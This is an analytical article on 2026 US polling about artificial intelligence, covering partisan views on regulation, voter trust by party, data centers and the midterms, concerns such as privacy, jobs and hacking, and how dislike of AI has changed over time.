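Annenberg asked whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-five percent of respondents chose "too little". The share was 77% among Democrats, 72% among independents and 53% among Republicans. Annenberg counted independents who lean toward a party with that party.

This is good evidence that many people in both parties want more regulation. The Republican majority is thin, and the margin of error for about 510 Republicans is at least 4 points. But few Republicans can have wanted less regulation, because only 8% of the whole sample, about 106 people, chose "too much". Even if all of them were Republicans, they would be about a fifth of the Republicans polled.

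The gap between the parties in the Annenberg survey is 24 points, about the same as the 23-point gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who viewed AI negatively in the NBC poll. Annenberg called its result bipartisan, while Smith called NBC's a partisan divide. Both descriptions are fair, because 53% is a majority and 33% isn't. But a reader who saw only the labels would think the parties were much further apart in the NBC poll.

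People can want more regulation without disliking AI. Among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive, 43% thought the government had done too little.

People who want "more" regulation may not want the same regulation. One voter may be thinking of chatbots for children, another of water use, and a third of political bias in AI's answers. Politico's poll, which was a little more specific, found that only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out and leave AI to the market. About three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles whose details companies would work out. Those last two options are very different, and an AI company would much prefer the second. The combined figure shows that few Trump voters want no rules, but not how strict they want the rules to be.

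The same poll found that Trump's supporters disagreed about whether to make AI safe and well regulated, even if China developed it faster, or to develop it as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Among Trump voters who don't identify with his MAGA movement, 54% chose safety. MAGA voters were evenly split, with 42% on each side.

In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters a similar question, whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats. The difference is within the margin of error for groups of this size, so Republicans may not have been keener on rules than Democrats, but they showed no sign of being less keen, even though the question mentioned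 China. Almost a quarter of all voters weren't sure.

Voters in both camps also leaned toward national rules. In the Politico poll, 59% of Trump voters and 51% of Harris voters thought the federal government should set them, while 24% and 27% preferred the states. Politicians were fighting over the narrower question of whether federal law should block states from making their own rules. The White House opposed an AI safety bill in Utah, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's efforts to override state laws. Voters who want federal rules might still be angry if the federal government stopped a state like Utah from acting first.

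The Wisconsin survey found a clearer party difference on federal funding for AI research, which 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported. In the NBC poll, by contrast, Democrats were more hostile to AI than Republicans. The Wisconsin question probably measured attitudes to government spending on science as much as attitudes to AI, because the gap shrank to four points when the researchers asked about industry funding.

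Democrats and Republicans agree more on data centers. Krugman's *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans said they would oppose one in their neighborhood. Respondents were reacting to the same concrete proposal, a large building nearby, and didn't have to guess what "regulation" means.

By September, the press was also reporting agreement between the parties on AI's environmental effects. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) covered a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute, which found that Americans had grown more concerned about those effects over the past year. A national increase doesn't by itself show that both parties became more concerned, because a large change in one party could produce it. And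 even if the parties agreed completely about the environment, that wouldn't mean the dislike in the NBC poll was bipartisan.

### What "up for grabs" meant

Bill McInturff, the Republican pollster on the NBC survey, told Smith that AI was "up for grabs". He meant that either party could still win an advantage on it, because few voters preferred one party's handling of it to the other's. Democrats had 19% and Republicans 20%, each party's lowest figure on any issue in the poll.

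The parties are less evenly matched on most political issues than they were on AI. Democrats have led on healthcare in every reading the pollsters list since October 1991, and Republicans led by 27 points on border security in March. A candidate from the favored party can expect some voters to trust the party automatically on that issue. Neither party had a reputation on AI that its candidates could rely on in this way.

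McInturff's remark was about trust in the parties, not how Democrats and Republicans feel about AI, so it would hold even though Democrats dislike AI much more. It may be a little optimistic, however, because some voters who chose "neither" might not believe a plan from either party.

Annenberg's comparison of Trump with Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent in 2024, partly supports the idea that party loyalty is weaker on AI. Twenty-two percent of both Democrats and Republicans thought Harris would have regulated AI about as well as Trump. On immigration, 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans rated the two about the same. The political scientist Matt Levendusky saw a chance for either party to win people over.

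Party loyalty was still strong. Seventy-three percent of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better on AI. That 65-point gap was large, even though it was the smallest of the eight issues in the survey. Many voters without a settled view of AI policy evidently answered according to their view of Trump.

### Who had gained by the midterms

Polls in September disagreed about which party voters trusted more on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans led Democrats by 42% to 40%. The lead was within the margin of error, but AI was the only issue on which Republicans were ahead. They led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30.

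A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a "significant advantage" on AI and that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate it. On September 29, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) showed Democrats ahead on AI by 42% to 29%, and 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. In early October, Navigator Research found a smaller Democratic lead, with many people unsure or trusting neither party. A majority disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

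Both parties' support on AI is about double what it was in March, but the two polls aren't directly comparable. NBC's pollsters offered "both about the same" and "neither" as answers. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, which pushes voters toward naming a party, usually their own.

The Democrats' 13-point lead on AI in the Quinnipiac poll was only one point more than their lead in the race for the House of Representatives. Voters who preferred Democrats in general seem to have preferred them on AI too. Both parties still scored lowest on AI out of seven issues, as they had in the NBC poll, so McInturff's description remained accurate five weeks before the election.

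Republicans lost the midterms in November. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) described most voters as exhausted and exasperated by Trump, after a survey of midterm voters in all 50 states. AI played some part through data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that over half of voters called data centers a major factor, and that big majorities opposed having one built in their community.

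CBS concluded that this opposition had benefited Democrats, because most opponents of data centers voted for them. That may overstate the issue's effect. Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers, so most opponents would have voted Democratic even if the issue had changed no votes. Most Republicans in the exit polls also didn't want a data center nearby, but they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

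## What people say when surveys ask about particular harms

Several pollsters asked about particular harms or invited people to explain their views, which the NBC poll did not do. The answers support some of the outlets' explanations, but they also include worries that the outlets hardly mentioned.

### Privacy ahead of jobs

Pollsters for Fox News interviewed 1,001 registered voters between April 17 and 20, 2026, about six weeks after the NBC poll. They asked whether AI hurts or helps six areas of life, and voters could also answer that it makes no difference. The figures are percentages.

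| Area | Hurts | Helps | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's privacy | 63 | 13 | 23 |
| U.S. job creation | 56 | 21 | 21 |
| The national economy | 42 | 27 | 30 |
| People's daily lives | 38 | 33 | 28 |
| Voters' own lives | 30 | 26 | 43 |
| U.S. competitiveness | 32 | 38 | 29 |

Privacy drew the most criticism, and its seven-point lead over job creation is too large for sampling error to explain. Neither Tangermann in Futurism nor Kendal in The Blaze gave privacy as a main reason for the public's dislike of AI. Gizmodo did list surveillance, and Angelo's Fortune article ended with a pollster's comment that briefly mentions privacy.

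Majorities in Pew Research Center's February survey also thought AI would put their personal information at risk (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). About half of the 3,488 adults Pew surveyed in June expected AI to make patients' health information less secure (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, 2026).

Privacy could well be a cause of the dislike, but lopsided survey answers don't show that it's the main one. Few people can think of a way for AI to improve privacy, while many can imagine it creating jobs, so the privacy question was likely to get the most lopsided result. People have also complained for years about what social media companies do with their data, and most of them still have accounts.

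Voters were much less negative about AI's effect on themselves. Only 30% thought it hurt their own lives, while 54% had an unfavorable view of it. So at least

54 − 30 = 24%

of voters disliked AI without thinking that it hurt them personally. That is 44% of everyone who disliked it. A higher electricity bill or a lost job is a personal harm, so neither can be the direct reason for these voters' dislike, unless they were thinking of harm still to come or harm to someone else.

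### The job market and one's own job

Many people seem to expect AI to threaten other people's jobs more than their own. The Quinnipiac University Poll called 1,397 adults between March 19 and 23 and asked whether advances in AI were likely to lead to fewer job opportunities, more, or about the same number. Seventy percent expected fewer and 7% expected more. But only 30% of employed respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their own jobs obsolete.

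About 63% of the adults in that poll were employed, so workers who feared for their own jobs made up

0.63 × 0.30 ≈ 19%

of all adults. Since 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, these workers can be at most about a third of the pessimists. The question skipped students and people looking for work, though, and they may have the most to fear.

Gen Z, the youngest adults, show the same contrast. Eighty-one percent expected fewer job opportunities, the highest share of any generation, but only 26% of those with jobs were concerned about their own. A 22-year-old cashier may feel secure in their current job and still expect trouble finding the office job they trained for.

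Office workers were more likely than manual workers to be concerned about their own jobs (32% to 22%), but less likely to expect AI to do more harm than good (50% to 59%). Though each difference is only about the size of its sampling error, together they fit badly with the idea that pessimism about AI comes mainly from people's fear for their own jobs.

Later in the year, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 65% of adults saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. In that poll, for ABC, the Washington Post and the research firm Ipsos, majorities of every age, party and income group held this view. Because this fear is so widespread, it does little to explain why young voters were so much more negative than older ones in the NBC poll.

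### Who brings up electricity bills

How often people cite electricity bills depends heavily on whether the pollster mentions them first. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 65% of adults opposed an AI data center in their community and 24% supported one. Interviewers then read opponents three possible reasons and asked which applied. Seventy-two percent chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise.

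UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), published on September 14, also found 65% opposed among 1,000 respondents. But the University of Massachusetts Amherst researchers asked people to explain their view of data centers in their own words, then used AI to sort the answers. The environment and natural resources came up in 28% of answers, land use and local disruption in 15%, distrust of AI and its industry in 13%, and utility bills in 10%.

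Even if that 10% is a share of all respondents, and every one of them opposed a data center, only

10 / 65 ≈ 15%

of opponents brought up bills. The gap between 15% and 72% is mostly a result of how the pollsters asked. People with a list can agree to all of it, while people writing an answer tend to stop after their first thought or two. The sorting may also have put complaints about "using too much power" under the environment, which would hide some worry about cost.

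*Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported on a September poll by Navigator Research, a progressive group, that again gave people a list of concerns. The top concern about data centers, at 44%, was that they would use too much energy and raise utility costs. That answer combines an environmental objection with a financial one, so the poll can't show which mattered more.

Jesse Rhodes, one of the UMass poll's directors, noted that most opponents of data centers described local harms and relatively few mentioned a general objection to generative AI.

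Navigator's results by place suggest some connection. In rural areas, where much of the construction is happening, 37% of people had a favorable view of AI and 55% an unfavorable one. Suburban residents split 42% to 51%, and urban residents were slightly favorable, 47% to 45%. Party can't be the reason, because rural areas lean Republican and Trump's voters viewed AI more favorably than Harris's. But age could explain some of the difference, since rural Americans are older on average and people over 55 also viewed AI less favorably in this poll.

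### Weapons and company leaders

Quinnipiac asked whether people supported or opposed the military "using AI to select military targets". Most people opposed it, but Republicans supported it by 56% to 27%, while Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%. On the military's use of AI for surveillance, 45% were in favor and 44% were against.

Democrats and young adults, the groups most opposed to AI targeting, also gave AI its worst ratings in the NBC poll. This overlap would appear if Tangermann's explanation were right, but it would also appear if people who already disliked AI objected to most new uses of it, or if Democrats objected to most things the military did under Trump.

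Surveys offer plenty of support for Kendal's explanation, distrust of the industry. In the March Quinnipiac University poll, 76% thought businesses weren't doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. By the end of September, Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 59% of adults in Pew's February survey distrusted companies on AI.

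In the same Pew survey, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative impact on society, so at least 19% distrusted the companies without expecting this. In addition, 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI.

### Hacking, schools and thinking for oneself

The ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos poll covers the longest list of harms. Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults between October 9 and 13 and asked how high the risk was that the growth of AI would lead to each:

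- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73% saw a high risk.
- The elimination of many jobs: 65%.
- People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62%.
- More economic inequality: 54%.
- Human extinction: 33%.

Hacking was the top concern, though news outlets did not give it as one of the main reasons for the public's dislike of AI in March. Voters may not have been thinking about it then either, because much of the news about AI agents getting out of control came later in the year.

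The fear of losing the ability to think for oneself is older, and the outlets probably should have given it more attention. Quinnipiac found in April 2025 that 83% of adults were concerned AI would diminish the youngest generation's ability to think for themselves. In March 2026, 64% expected AI to do more harm than good in education, compared with 55% for their own daily lives and 45% for health care. KYMA reported that 56% in NBC's September poll thought a school that prohibits AI would prepare students better than one that uses it. Sadler of The Washington Times came closest to this worry among the writers on the NBC result when she mentioned the decline of reading and writing.

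People's answers about extinction depend a lot on how the question is worded. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Two weeks later, only 33% told Ipsos that the risk of extinction was high. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, took the Quinnipiac result to mean that 73% believe there is a risk. That may well be true, but someone can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely, such as a plane crash. Kendal's point about executives' warnings looks strong or fairly weak depending on which figure a reader sees.

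Ipsos also asked about AI as a whole. Fifty-seven percent called it bad for society and 42% good, but people were almost evenly split on whether it was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally. The Fox News poll had a much lower figure for personal harm, probably in large part because it allowed the answer "no difference".

### Whether dislike has grown

The table lists the questions that pollsters have repeated, each of which is its own series. Figures are percentages of adults, except where noted.

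| Question | Results |
|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37 (2021), 38 (2022), 52 (2023), 51 (2024), 50 (2025), 52 (2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44 (April 2025), 55 (March 2026), 53 (September 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will mean fewer job opportunities | 56 (April 2025), 70 (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: concerned AI may make my job obsolete (workers) | 24 (May 2023), 21 (April 2025), 30 (March 2026) |
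| Navigator: unfavorable view of AI | 41 (December 2025), 51 (September 2026) |
| Navigator: oppose a local data center | 32 (December 2025), 58 (September 2026) |
| UMass: Trump has handled AI poorly | 50 (March 2026), 57 (September 2026) |

Pew has the longest series, which McClain and Park reported through June 2026. Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and the figure has barely moved since. Pew described AI a little differently in 2021, but that can't explain a jump two years later. The rise in PJM's capacity price in June 2025 and the Iran war, which began in February 2026, can't explain the jump because both came after it. People may already have feared for their jobs in 2023, but they had seen few layoffs that companies blamed on AI.

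The headline of a June Futurism article, *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, does not reflect this. Landymore cited Pew's finding that 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society and 16% a positive one. His only comparison with an earlier year was for chatbot use, which rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49%. To his credit, he said the reason for the gap between use and opinion was unclear, and he offered forced use at work only as something "you could argue".

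Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows a more recent change, an 11-point rise in under a year in the share of people who expect AI to do more harm than good. The share expecting more good fell by four points and the share with no opinion fell by seven, so on balance most of the increase came from people who previously had no opinion. Pew's question may have missed this change because many people were already more concerned than excited about AI. Someone could have felt that way in 2025 and decided only later that AI would make their own life worse.

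Of the explanations in the news coverage, fear for the job market fits that rise best, since it grew by 14 points over the same period, while dissatisfaction with companies' transparency grew by only three. But pessimism about education also grew, by ten points, so people may have come to dislike AI more in general and given more negative answers to almost every question about it.

Expectations of harm from AI in daily life had stopped rising by September, even though Quinnipiac conducted that month's poll after what it called "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Either the warnings had little effect on these expectations, or something else offset their effect.

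Navigator's measure is the closest to NBC's because it covers overall opinion of AI. AI's net rating fell from +8 in December to -9 in September but was back at +1 by early October, so part of the fall was probably sampling error. Opposition to local data centers rose much more, by 26 points. UMass compared March with September only on Trump's handling of AI, which people can dislike because they dislike Trump. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* cites YouGov polling in which negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% over three years.

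Together, these series support the press's claim of a growing backlash, though the growth came in steps and varied by question. None of them shows how NBC's own rating has changed since March.

Polls on whether AI is moving too fast can't reliably show a trend, because four organizations asked different questions and the first poll covered only registered voters. The share who think it is moving too fast was 59% in a January Fox News poll, nearly two-thirds in Pew's February survey, and over 70% in an Economist/YouGov poll that Axios cites. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) then reported 64% in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. Differences between the polls could explain why alarm appears to surge and then fade before the midterms.

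The 70% who told NBC in September that they were more worried than excited about AI can cause the same confusion. Pew offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose in June. If those people had to choose and split evenly, Pew's 52% would become

52 + 37 / 2 ≈ 70%

without anyone changing their mind.

### Why people's reasons may not be causes

People tend to agree that a harm matters when a pollster names it. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. These answers are no doubt sincere, but respondents could call every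 goal important without choosing among them. In Navigator's poll, where people had to pick priorities from a wider range of issues, only 16% chose AI and 60% chose inflation and the cost of living.

A dislike of AI can also come before the reasons for it. In the Fox News poll, Democrats and independents were more likely to answer "hurts" than "helps" by double digits in all six areas, including national competitiveness. Voters under 30 were also negative about all six. If people had based their opinion of AI on one harm, such as layoffs, they should have been negative about jobs and fairly neutral about the rest. Uniformly negative answers are more likely to come from people who already dislike AI and apply that feeling to whatever the interviewer mentions. Some people may instead have thought about all six areas and found harm in each, though that seems less common.

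The Fox News article stated that "viewing the new technology as harmful leads to an overall negative opinion", but the poll shows only that the two often go together. A person who thinks AI destroys jobs may dislike it for that reason, or may believe it destroys jobs because they already dislike it for something else, such as AI-written emails.

Experiments can separate the two possibilities. Hoes and Gilardi ran one on headlines about catastrophe, but they reported a change in how dangerous people thought AI was, not in how much they liked it. Politico's question about a $5 monthly charge comes closer to testing the effect of bills, though people were judging a data center rather than AI.

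An experiment could also use the NBC question. A pollster could tell a random half of the sample how much data centers have added to electricity bills, then ask everyone how they feel about AI. With 7,000 people, the margin of error on the difference between the two halves would be

1.96 × √(0.5 / 3,500) ≈ 0.023

so an effect of three points would be detectable. A year of paying the bills might do much more than a sentence about them, however.

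To measure slower effects, pollsters have to question the same people repeatedly. Pew already draws its samples from a standing panel, so it could compare the answers that members gave in different years. If people who began to fear for jobs in one survey became more negative about AI in the next, that would suggest the fear was a cause of the dislike. If the dislike came first, the jobs explanation would be doubtful.

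### Evidence for and against each explanation

| Explanation | Survey evidence for it | Survey evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | 72% of data center opponents agreed it was a reason (Quinnipiac University Poll); AI is less popular in rural areas, where many data centers are going up (Boudreau) | Bills came up in only 10% of answers when people used their own words (UMass Poll) |
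| Fear for jobs | 70% expect fewer job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Only 30% of workers fear for their own jobs, and office workers fear more but are less pessimistic about AI (Quinnipiac University Poll) |
| Military use in Iran | 51% oppose AI target selection, including most Democrats and young adults (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Concern about AI was already as high in 2023 (McClain and Park) |
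| Distrust of the industry | 74% have little or no trust in AI companies' leaders (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Dissatisfaction with transparency rose three points while expected harm rose 11 (Quinnipiac University Poll) |
| Warnings of catastrophe | 33% see a high risk of human extinction (ABC News) | Expected harm in daily life didn't rise between March and September, despite new warnings (Quinnipiac University Poll) |
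| Unease in both parties | 77% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans are more worried than excited (KYMA) | 63% of Democrats but 47% of Republicans call AI bad for society (ABC News) |
| Privacy, which few outlets mentioned | 63% think AI hurts privacy, the highest figure for any of six areas (Fox News) | Only 30% think AI hurts their own lives (Fox News) |
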